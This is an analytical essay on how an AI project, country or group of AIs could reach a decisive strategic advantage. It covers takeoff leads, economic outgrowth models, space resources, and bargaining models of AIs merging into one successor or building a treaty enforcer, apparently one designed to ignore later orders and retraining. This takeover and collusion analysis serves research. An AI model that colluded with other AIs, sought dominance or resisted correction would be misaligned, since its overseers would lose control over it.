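Bostrom's best answer is that progress might speed up sharply near the end. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and it starts six months ahead of its rival. It takes nine months to reach the *crossover*, the point after which most further improvement comes from the AI's own work, and only three more to finish. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, when its rival is still three months from the crossover. An ordinary lead of six months would leave the two AIs very far apart when the leader finishes.

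The example works because the lead is longer than the final stage. If the lead were one month, the rival would pass the crossover in month 10 and finish in month 13, and the leader would have to act very quickly. If the final stage took only a week, a one-month lead would be ample. Both sides could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how long the final stage will take, for which there is no precedent.

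In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, an attack on an undefended rival always succeeds, so the shape of the takeoff makes no difference. They acknowledged that the shape would matter if the chance of success depended on how capable each side was. That seems more realistic for most kinds of conflict, so Bostrom's point still holds.

Kokotajlo once argued that a lead could be decisive even without such a burst. If a 30-year technological lead was enough to conquer the world during the industrial era, and AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that size are fairly common. But in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the argument because leads measured in time also shrink when progress speeds up. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many ideas that the others lack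 to stay three years ahead.

He compared the rivals to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds, as it would if every project kept all its discoveries to itself. If 90 per cent of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which stands for discoveries that everyone can use, the gap in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo still thought a company might gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start. He also accepted that the lead in ideas might matter more than the lead in time, which would make secrecy more valuable to the leader.

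### How long the lag might be

Grace reports that in the historical cases Bostrom examined, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expected this lead to shrink as more projects compete, because newcomers fill the gaps between levels of capability. Several companies now appear to be close together at the front, which suggests a short lead. Unpredictable jumps in progress would lengthen the lead, because the first project to make a jump might be alone at the new level for a long time.

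A lead in capability also does not have to belong to a single agent. Grace pointed out that the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might control them. Control of new technologies is usually spread out in this way.

Test scores are a poor guide to the lag because they don't measure how many days the weaker developer needs to catch up. Developers may also keep their strongest models to themselves, so the public ranking could be wrong. But if the race stays close, the lag between the first two superintelligences would be short. To form a singleton, the leader would then need a very fast attack, a rival that was slow to defend itself, or a final burst of progress shorter than the lag.

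### Whether a leader would use its advantage

A power that could take over the world might choose not to. The usual precedent is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that decisions about diplomacy, military deployments and demobilisation depended on how long the monopoly would last. Some people wanted to exploit it while it lasted. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of a chapter of Bostrom's book, names the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell among the supporters of a preventive war against the Soviet Union.

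The American government tried a gentler approach in 1946. Under the Baruch plan, it would have handed its nuclear weapons to an international agency, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed penalties for breaking the rules. Stalin saw that the Western countries could outvote him, and the plan failed.

The American nuclear monopoly may never have been decisive. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, one reader suggested that the United States could have struck Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. The bombers would also have had to get past strong air defences, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. If that reply is right, a four-year lead in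 the most destructive weapon of the time was too short to be decisive, and American restraint is weak evidence of how a power with a decisive advantage would behave.

Bostrom gave several reasons why an AI would be less hesitant than a government. One is that it might not share the aversion to risk common among people and states. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory to gain a little more. But an AI's attitude to risk would depend on its goals and does not follow from its intelligence. An AI with the square-root utility function described earlier could be as cautious as any government.

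Human conspirators also have to worry about each other. A faction with 60 per cent of the power could crush the other 40 per cent, but its members might then turn on one another, and that fear may stop them from starting. A single AI would not have this problem, though the problem could return if the AI worked through many copies whose loyalty was uncertain, or if it still needed the approval of a divided company or government.

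A first strike in the 1940s would also have killed enormous numbers of people. A participant in an online discussion, *the abruptness of nuclear weapons*, guessed that the United States held back because killing millions without the excuse of self-defence was politically unacceptable, and added that what counts as a decisive advantage depends on one's values. A government unwilling to kill millions gains no usable advantage from a weapon that can win only by doing so. Bostrom worried that a superintelligence might find a way to disarm every other country without killing anyone, and a government that would never have ordered a nuclear attack might well agree to that.

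## How a leader could outgrow its rivals

A leader might not have to fight or disarm its rivals if its economy grew fast enough, for long enough, to leave them with a tiny share of world output. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The route appeals to would-be leaders because it breaks no international rules. Other countries might still go to war to stop it, but Davidson set that possibility aside.

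### Why growth would have to accelerate

In ordinary growth, when two economies grow at the same constant percentage rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same, so the leader keeps its relative lead but doesn't extend it. For example, if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both double every 30 years, the American economy will still be eight times as large a century later.

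*Superexponential growth* is growth whose rate rises as the economy gets larger. Davidson expected it to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. Today a country can spend its output on more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI it could, and the new workers would produce more output to spend on still more workers. He acknowledged that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

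He illustrated the idea with the equation

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is an economy's starting output, $t$ is time and $k$ is the strength of the feedback. An economy that follows this equation grows at the rate $kY$, so doubling its size also doubles its growth rate. Suppose $k$ is 0.1 and two countries start with outputs of 1 and 0.8:

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
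|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 9 | 10 | 2.9 | 78% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.8 | 96% |

At time 10 the leader's output would be infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then.

The follower is on the same path as the leader, 2.5 units of time behind. It reaches an output of 1 at time 2.5 and an output of 100 at time 12.4. The delay stays the same while the gap in output grows, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3 per cent. If output later doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large. Output would have to double at least that often for the argument to work. Davidson thought that doubling times of a few weeks might be possible at the limits of technology.

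By the same arithmetic, the lead is temporary. If physical limits stopped both economies at an output of 100, the follower would catch up 2.5 units of time after the leader reached that limit. The leader would have to use its dominance before then.

The equation also assumes that each country is a closed economy with a single kind of output, that all countries get the new technology at the same time, and that none copies another. Davidson considered what happens when these assumptions fail.

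### Trade and supply chains

Countries that trade freely grow as a unit, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded freely among themselves without it, they would outgrow it. Davidson doubted that the United States could raise its share by negotiating better terms of trade, because a country whose share would shrink without trade can't demand them. A leader with more than half of world output could stop trading and still outgrow the rest, so it could insist on terms that preserved its lead.

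Davidson thought the leader in AI might well come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output rose eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 72 per cent. The comparison is generous to the United States, since Britain took four centuries and started from almost nothing. An alliance could reach a majority sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5 per cent of world output, though losing any one of them would end that majority.

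A second difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country cut off from ASML would have to rediscover its methods. Davidson replied that even if an abrupt end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would keep that share. If output was doubling at least once a year, the leader would soon recover, and it could lose less output by withdrawing from trade gradually.

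This reply requires the losses to be roughly equal. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would produce the same amount. A supplier that nobody can replace could also demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with the runner-up.

### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

Davidson found the diffusion of technology the most convincing objection. Rivals can copy what the leader has to invent, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. Copying is common in AI too. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, partly with training techniques that American companies had developed. Physical products such as robots are even harder to protect, because any buyer can take them apart.

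Companies also have a strong incentive to sell abroad. When an American firm sells a robot to a German one, both gain, and the rest of the world learns something about making robots, which neither firm has a reason to prevent. A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to ban many such sales, making its country poorer for a while to increase its share of the world economy.

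Davidson thought many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies to gain dominance. He thought such an attempt was more likely if a small group seized power in a coup and used obedient AIs to run the government and the economy. An American-led alliance might also extend its existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, though its members might fear that some members would later do the same to the others.

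Kokotajlo (2019) believed that rivals would copy a leader too slowly to matter. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the essay whose main argument he later withdrew, he expected leaks and spying to continue at about their present rate even if technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, because the people and institutions involved would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but he argued that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project does. In a later exchange with Davidson, he added that once AIs do the research, hardly any humans will know the secrets, and that a product may be obsolete by the time a rival has copied it.

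His correction in the discussion of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* weakens this argument. He still expected leaks to lag behind progress, but he was no longer sure that this would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink as shared discoveries speed everyone up.

Davidson answered that copying would also speed up if the copiers had capable AI. A copier can study a finished product, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as it speeds up inventing. He also expected the technology to spread because AI is most valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and human labour, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to advise German manufacturers, for example, so German factories would build many of the first advanced robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany.

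Kokotajlo accepted that the robots would be built abroad, but doubted this would help the host countries much, because European colonisers had also built mines and railways on other people's land. He also expected only the leader to have superintelligence during the period that mattered. The two agreed that a leader could outgrow the world if it held more than half of all useful physical capital, such as factories and machines, before anyone else had comparable AI.

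Suppose a country starts with a quarter of the world's physical capital and has a six-month lead. Even if no other country's capital grows, it must triple its own in those six months to match the rest of the world combined, which means doubling it every 3.8 months. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year immediately after AGI. At that rate the country would finish with only 32 per cent of the world's capital. Kokotajlo expected much faster growth, because superintelligence would by then have designed better factories. There is little evidence for either estimate, because nobody has yet seen a fully automated industry reproduce itself.

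A single company could control its own sales more easily than a country could, but it would start much smaller. Davidson estimated the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion in physical capital and had nine months before its rivals caught up would need to double its holdings every month to outgrow them. He thought this unlikely, but later considered it more likely after deciding that the nine months should begin once AI had already improved itself well beyond AGI. The company's government would also have strong security reasons to intervene.

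### The RAND model

The outcome depends on whether reinvestment widens the gap between the two sides faster than copying narrows it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, models this contest between a leading bloc and a following one. It defines such an advantage as a situation in which the gap keeps widening on its own until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

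The model tracks the gaps between the sides in AI quality, in how widely their economies use AI, and in hardware, meaning chips, data centres and energy. Some versions also track the gap in other capital. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful. Let $x$ be the gap in quality and $z$ the gap in use, both measured as logarithms. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, they change as follows:

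$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z \qquad\qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

The two $\lambda$ terms describe what each gap does by itself. A negative value means that it closes, for example through copying, and at −0.14 it halves about every five years. A positive $\lambda_x$ represents an *intelligence explosion*, in which better AI speeds up the improvement of AI. The other two terms link the gaps: $\beta$ is how much use improves quality, and $\rho$ is how much quality increases use. The gaps keep widening if $\lambda_x + \lambda_z$ is positive or if

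$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both $\lambda$ terms are −0.2, so each gap would close quickly by itself, but $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9. The gaps widen because the product of $\beta$ and $\rho$ (0.81) is greater than the product of the $\lambda$ terms (0.04). In another, both $\lambda$ terms are −0.25, $\beta$ is 0.05 and $\rho$ is 0.1. The lead fades because the product of $\beta$ and $\rho$ (0.005) is less than the product of the $\lambda$ terms (0.0625).

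Sytsma then varied how quickly investment responds to higher productivity and whether a shortage of hardware limits the use of AI, which gives four cases:

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | The gap widens if quality and use reinforce each other strongly enough. | Scarcity restrains the leader unless its income lets it expand hardware faster than its rival. |
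| **Slow investment** | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens more slowly. | The result depends on the delayed effects of quality, hardware and capital on one another. |

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma used a *Monte Carlo* simulation, which runs a model many times with values drawn at random. Each of the 4,000 runs covered 20 years. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. Sytsma separately counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If two blocs start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio.

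The shortest and longest head starts gave these results:

| Head start | Investment | Gap tends to close | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Across all 4,000 runs, the gap tended to close in about 21 per cent, reached 100-fold in 51 per cent, and widened more slowly in the remaining 28 per cent. In that group, the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the gap closed.

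These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values, so they should not be read as probabilities. $\lambda_x$ ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60 per cent of the draws involved an intelligence explosion of some strength. Sytsma based the upper limit on estimates that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast, and assumed that only the leader would benefit from a quarter of the speed-up. If that share were an eighth, the upper limit would be half as high and fewer than half of the draws would involve an intelligence explosion.

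There was an intelligence explosion in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. In 80 of the other 82, the leader reached that gap by reinvesting its income in hardware. In only two did the loop between quality and use produce the gap on its own, because wider use usually led to a hardware shortage. Sytsma concluded that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary.

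Both parts of that conclusion need some qualification. The range for $\lambda_x$ implies that about 2,500 runs had an intelligence explosion. The gap would widen in all of them, but in more than a fifth it had not reached 100-fold after 20 years. Extreme dominance without an intelligence explosion is possible in this model but rare, since the gap reached 100-fold in only about 5 per cent of the roughly 1,500 other runs.

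Outgrowing rivals is also slow. Sytsma's shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, although the fastest runs took about three years. This would give rivals plenty of time to respond, compared with an attack that takes days or weeks.

Sytsma tested two responses, each starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. The first denied the leader advanced chips and other supplies, which would slow its research and expansion. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. The second used technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Its strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 19 per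 cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion and 1 per cent of those with one.

Starting earlier generally helped because the follower had a smaller gap to close. During an intelligence explosion, the strongest denial policy succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began early. According to the summary, weak early measures beat strong late ones. But without an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked almost as well after a modest delay.

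The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that it reliably does what its owners want. Sytsma found that dropping the first assumption would change the timing without ruling out a decisive advantage. The model also holds the strength of each effect constant for 20 years. If catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would eventually settle at a large but finite size. The model includes only two blocs, so no third country can help the follower.

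The model also measures income, which is not the same as power. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson thought a country so far ahead would probably find a way to neutralise those weapons eventually. But growth would then be only a means to a military advantage, and the leader would still have to act before its rivals could protect themselves.

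### Seizing resources in space

If technology has limits, a leader that outgrew everyone on Earth would eventually stop growing, and its rivals would catch up. It might prevent this by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a leader that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all its rivals combined.

Davidson distinguished between using space to create dominance and using it to lock dominance in. If countries claim space resources in proportion to their output, a country with 60 per cent of world output gets 60 per cent of the resources and is no more dominant than before. But a country that temporarily had 90 per cent of output would get 90 per cent of the resources, and would keep them after the others had matched its technology. *how to make the future better* warns that a company could make a temporary lead permanent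 in the same way. Space would create dominance only if the race were winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than 90 per cent of the resources. Davidson left open whether it would be. Rivals who saw what was happening would have good reason to resist.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the first to start building a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would have a large advantage. The first collectors would power the mining of asteroids, which would supply material for more collectors. In one example, an initial investment of $500 million grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival starting then would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also place its collectors closer to the Sun and shade its rival's. At first, the leader might pass for an ordinary mining company, although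 the author was only about 20 per cent sure that anyone could manage this, and then only briefly.

A large state could easily afford $40 billion, but the time needed to build and launch so much equipment might be a bigger obstacle. One reader objected that no country with self-reproducing industry would wait so long to begin, since it would already be racing to expand on Earth. Another pointed out that most of the necessary technology does not exist, and that developing it would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme and very hard to hide. Davidson suspected that Earth had enough room for growth to settle the contest before anyone reached this stage. If so, expanding into space would mostly make an existing winner's position permanent.

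## How several AIs could merge into one

A leading AI that attacks its rivals may lose, and one that tries to outgrow them may need a decade. AIs of similar strength might prefer to merge by agreement if each could get more from a merger than from a fight.

### Trading or merging

Dai compared the costs of the two ways companies can cooperate. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce their contracts, and they miss good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but take on *agency costs*, the ongoing expense of office politics and monitoring among people with their own interests.

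Two AIs that traded would face the same costs as two companies. But if they built a joint successor and gave it everything they had, its only interest would be the goal they had chosen for it. They would need to check that goal only once, during construction. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. An existing AI could show its rival one program while running another, but both AIs could watch their successor being built.

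A merger would have four steps:

1. The AIs agree on what their successor will pursue.
2. They build it at a site that both can inspect.
3. They gradually transfer their resources to it.
4. They shut themselves down.

This is a drastic way to settle a dispute, so it needs some advantage over an ordinary deal to share resources.

### The room for a deal

In the earlier example, A had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 of the 100 units at stake. War was worth 48 units to A and 32 to B, so both would prefer any split that gave A between 48 and 68. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such a range exists whenever war is costly, neither side enjoys risk, and the parties can divide the prize. When both sides are neutral towards risk, the width of the range equals the cost of the war. A change in strength therefore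 moves the range without shrinking it. If A's chance of winning were 90 per cent, the range would run from 72 to 92.

The range is even wider for AIs that dislike risk. With the square-root utility function described earlier, A would accept as little as 28.8 units and B as little as 12.8.

Powell (2006) pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that rivals can bargain even over a prize that nobody can divide. If only one of two AIs, A and B, could control the Earth, they could draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance for A. If control is worth 100 units to each, the draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than war. However, the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

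Fearon gave two main reasons why rational parties might still go to war. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 100 units, and A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 while B puts its own at 0.6. A will demand at least 56 units and B at least 48, which adds up to more than the whole prize. With this level of destruction, no deal is acceptable to both sides if their estimates add up to more than 1.25.

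AIs might settle such disagreements more easily than governments do, by opening their records to each other. But an AI would lose some advantages by revealing them. If it disclosed a flaw in its rival's defences, for example, the rival could fix it. The rival could agree in advance to give it a larger share if a neutral checker confirmed the flaw. The two would then need to build a checker they both trusted with their most dangerous information, which is already much of the work of merging.

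But better information does not always bring peace. In Powell's account, Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

### Why promises are not enough

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. Suppose both AIs know that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. A could then get 72 units by fighting, so it would accept no less, leaving B with at most 28. B can get 32 by fighting now. Both would prefer a permanent split of 60 to 40 to war, but nothing binds A to it once A is stronger. B therefore attacks now to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it is quite sure that A will never attack.

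Powell derived a general condition for this kind of war. Let $d$ be the fraction of the prize that war destroys and $\Delta$ the coming rise in the rival's chance of winning. If the parties care about the distant future almost as much as the present, the declining party prefers to fight when

$$\Delta(1 - d) > d$$

In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is greater than 0.2. If A's chance were going to rise only to 0.8, B could hope for 36 units later and would do better to wait, since the tipping point is 0.85.

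The speed of the change also matters, because A can make concessions to B while A is still weak. Suppose the period before A's rise accounts for a tenth of the total value of the prize. A could give B all of that tenth and 28 per cent of the rest, or 35.2 units, which is enough to prevent an attack. If the period accounts for only a hundredth of the value, B can get at most 28.7 units and will attack. AIs whose strength changes within months while they contest resources that will last for billions of years would be much closer to the second case, so the commitment problem could be worse for them than it has been for states.

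A rising power can protect itself by giving up the source of its new strength. Fearon saw an example in the European custom of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A merger goes further, because once the rising power, A, has transferred its resources to a joint successor, there will be no stronger A to demand new terms. A has a reason to drag out the talks until its position improves, but its rival, B, can set a deadline and credibly threaten to fight if A misses it, since B would do better by fighting now than by waiting.

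Merging would also let the AIs stop spending resources on guarding against each other. Powell noted that states may choose war when deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. If A and B split 100 units 60 to 40, but each had to spend 30 per cent of its share on guarding against the other, they would keep 42 and 28 units, and both could expect more from a war.

### The handover

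At some points during a merger, one party could gain by cheating. Fearon illustrates this problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

A large advantage for whoever strikes first can make every peaceful split of resources unstable. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing 100 units, and a war would destroy 20 of them and leave the rest to the winner. A would win with a probability of 0.75 if it attacked by surprise, but only 0.45 if B did. A surprise attack is then worth 60 units to A and 44 to B. These add up to 104, so no division of the 100 units gives both AIs as much as they would expect from attacking first. Two AIs that have let each other's inspectors into their sites may be in this position, since each has learned where the other is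 vulnerable.

Transferring resources adds a *hold-up problem*, in which one party contributes first and depends on the other for a later benefit. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a study of AI agents that write their own contracts, gives the example of a customer who pays for a house that will take more than a year to build. AIs could limit the risk by making many small transfers in turn. If each transfer shifted the chance of winning a war by two percentage points, a party that attacked just after receiving one would gain about 1.6 units from it, but the war would destroy 20.

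The handover would be dangerous until the successor became strong enough to defeat either of the original AIs. The successor could then enforce the rest of the handover, so the originals would not have to shut down at the same instant.

The parties also need the successor to have the goal they agreed on. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that it pursues something worthless to both. The merger then has an expected value of 95 units in total, which is more than the 80 that would survive a war. On these numbers, some merger is better than war for both parties as long as the chance of failure is below 20 per cent.

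A cruder kind of merger would not require designing a new goal. In AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, a Chinese AI allies with a stolen copy of an American one. They mix hundreds of thousands of copies of both throughout the Chinese company's operations, so that neither can easily betray the other. But they remain separate agents with separate goals. The arrangement also depends on the humans who own the computers, and in the scenario the company soon freezes the American AI's copies.

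### What the successor would pursue

The usual proposal is that the successor should maximise a weighted sum of the original AIs' utilities:

$$U = w\,U_A + (1 - w)\,U_B$$

The idea goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. The AI researcher Andrew Critch explained it geometrically in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Each plan the successor could follow is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. Because the successor can also choose between plans at random, the points fill a region with no dents in its edge. A plan is *Pareto optimal* if no other plan would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Every such plan lies on the outer edge of the region, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights on A's and B's utilities.

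This leaves the choice of weights open. A successor that maximised A's utility and ignored B's would also be Pareto optimal, as Critch noted, but B would never agree to it. Bargaining has to settle the matter, starting from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party expects if the talks fail. Here it is 48 units for A and 32 for B. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should maximise the product of their gains over that point. If A gets $x$ units, the product is

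$$(x - 48)(68 - x)$$

which is greatest when $x$ is 58. A gets 58 units and B gets 42, so each gains 10 compared with war.

The weights given to the two AIs' utilities need not match the shares of resources their goals receive. If each AI's utility equals the number of units devoted to its goal, a successor with weights of 58 and 42 will devote all 100 units to A's goal, because each unit adds more to the weighted sum there. With equal weights, it will be indifferent between all possible divisions. If utility is instead the square root of the units devoted to the goal, maximizing the sum produces a compromise, and weights of about 54 and 46 lead to a division of 58 to 42.

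AIs whose utility rises linearly with resources could use a lottery instead. The successor would have a 58 per cent chance of pursuing only A's goal and a 42 per cent chance of pursuing only B's. Each party would get what it bargained for on average, but the merged AI would in effect be one of the originals. Critch suggested a less drastic option, making a tiny change to the utility functions that would curve the edge of the region of achievable utilities and let the parties aim at a particular division.

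A compromise is easiest when the parties want different things. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two of the three AIs care little about Earth, so they can leave it to the third and give up almost nothing they value.

### When the AIs make different predictions

Harsanyi's formula works only if the parties agree about the facts. Critch used an example to show what goes wrong when they don't. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either cut a cake in half or give all of it to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

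If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each person gets a utility of 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this plan. No robot with fixed weights can follow this plan, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake.

Critch proved that a Pareto optimal successor must judge each party's utility by that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability which that party gave to whatever the successor then observes. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A puts the chance of rain at 0.8 while B puts it at 0.2. If it rains, the new weights are in the ratio

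$$0.5 \times 0.8 : 0.5 \times 0.2 = 80 : 20$$

If they make the same forecasts for the next day and it rains again, the ratio becomes about 94 to 6.

Dai suggested in the 2008 message that the merged AI should average the two parties' probabilities as well as their utilities. In the cake example, a robot that did this with equal weights would treat red and green as equally likely and cut the cake in half whatever it saw. Alice and Bob would both prefer Critch's robot.

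The result implies that if the successor lasts a long time and one party's beliefs keep predicting better, that party's weight approaches 100 per cent, and a compromise that began as equal ends up serving a single goal. Both parties would accept this at the start because each expects to be the better predictor.

The more the AIs still disagreed when they merged, the more weight would shift. Fearon cites Harsanyi's argument that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimates, so AIs that had pooled their evidence might have little left to bet on. Critch assumed that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but he acknowledged that this is unrealistic when one party has seen evidence that the other hasn't. In that case, the less informed party might trade some of its weight for the evidence.

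### Mergers among many AIs

With more than two AIs, the order of the mergers and the division of the gains matter. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models a process in which parties make binding agreements and the resulting groups then make agreements with one another. In the model, the parties do best to divide the long-term gains from each merger instead of sharing each period's gains as they arrive. Under that rule, everyone benefits from merging, and *n* parties become a single group in at most *n* − 1 moves, so five AIs would need at most four.

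The payments can be very large because they grow in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), where δ is how much a party values the next period compared with the present one. This factor is 10 when δ is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Very patient AIs might therefore have to promise each other more than they currently own. The paper also warns that a union that is efficient for its members can be a cartel from everyone else's point of view, which would matter to any humans outside it.

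Dai also raised the possibility that AIs unable to merge could stay separate and adopt a common goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a simple example of why this may not create a single agent. Two agents share a utility function, and each must choose 0 or 1. The best outcome is for both to choose 1. But if each expects the other to choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck both choosing 0. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for each. Two agents could solve a problem this small by talking, but agents making millions of decisions at once could not discuss them all.

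### Unification by treaty

AIs that want to keep their own goals could build a system to enforce a treaty between them. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes an AI called Consensus-1 that combines features of a merger and a treaty. It replaces the AIs that design it, but its overriding purpose is to enforce the terms they agreed on, regardless of any later orders or attempts to retrain it. The AIs don't have to combine their utility functions, because the terms can refer to things both sides can observe, such as who controls which computers.

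In the 2026 sequel, the enforcer takes a long time to arrive because it needs special chips that can run nothing else. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so nobody can train a new model. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared computing power below 5 per cent of the total.

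The ban on training also stops the balance of power from shifting while the enforcer is being built. Under Powell's condition, this removes the motive for a preventive war. If one party evaded the ban enough to pull ahead, the others would have good reason to abandon the treaty before they fell too far behind.

Treaties between states often fail because later leaders ignore or reinterpret them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could remove this weakness. People die and their successors have different values, but an AI can store its goals digitally and correct any errors in the copy. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted, a majority vote among them will be wrong only about three times in a million. If a treaty's meaning were in doubt, its guardians could restore a saved version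 of the AI that originally interpreted it and ask. The paper concludes that institutions built this way could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if no outside power could overthrow them.

Their argument concerns what would be technically possible once the powers had agreed to set up such an institution, so it gives no reason to think they would agree. Permanence could also make the powers more hesitant, because any mistake in the design would last as long as the institution. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs are fairly but not completely certain that they have built their bargain into Consensus-1, and by then they can do little about any mistake.

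The technology for verifying a treaty does not have to lead to a singleton, because powers that have it could choose a reversible arrangement instead of a permanent enforcer. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a newer scenario from Kokotajlo's team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway improvement of AI by AI and check each other's compliance. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team recommends a deal between all the major powers. The plan aims to keep the process reversible.

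### Goals that are hard to read

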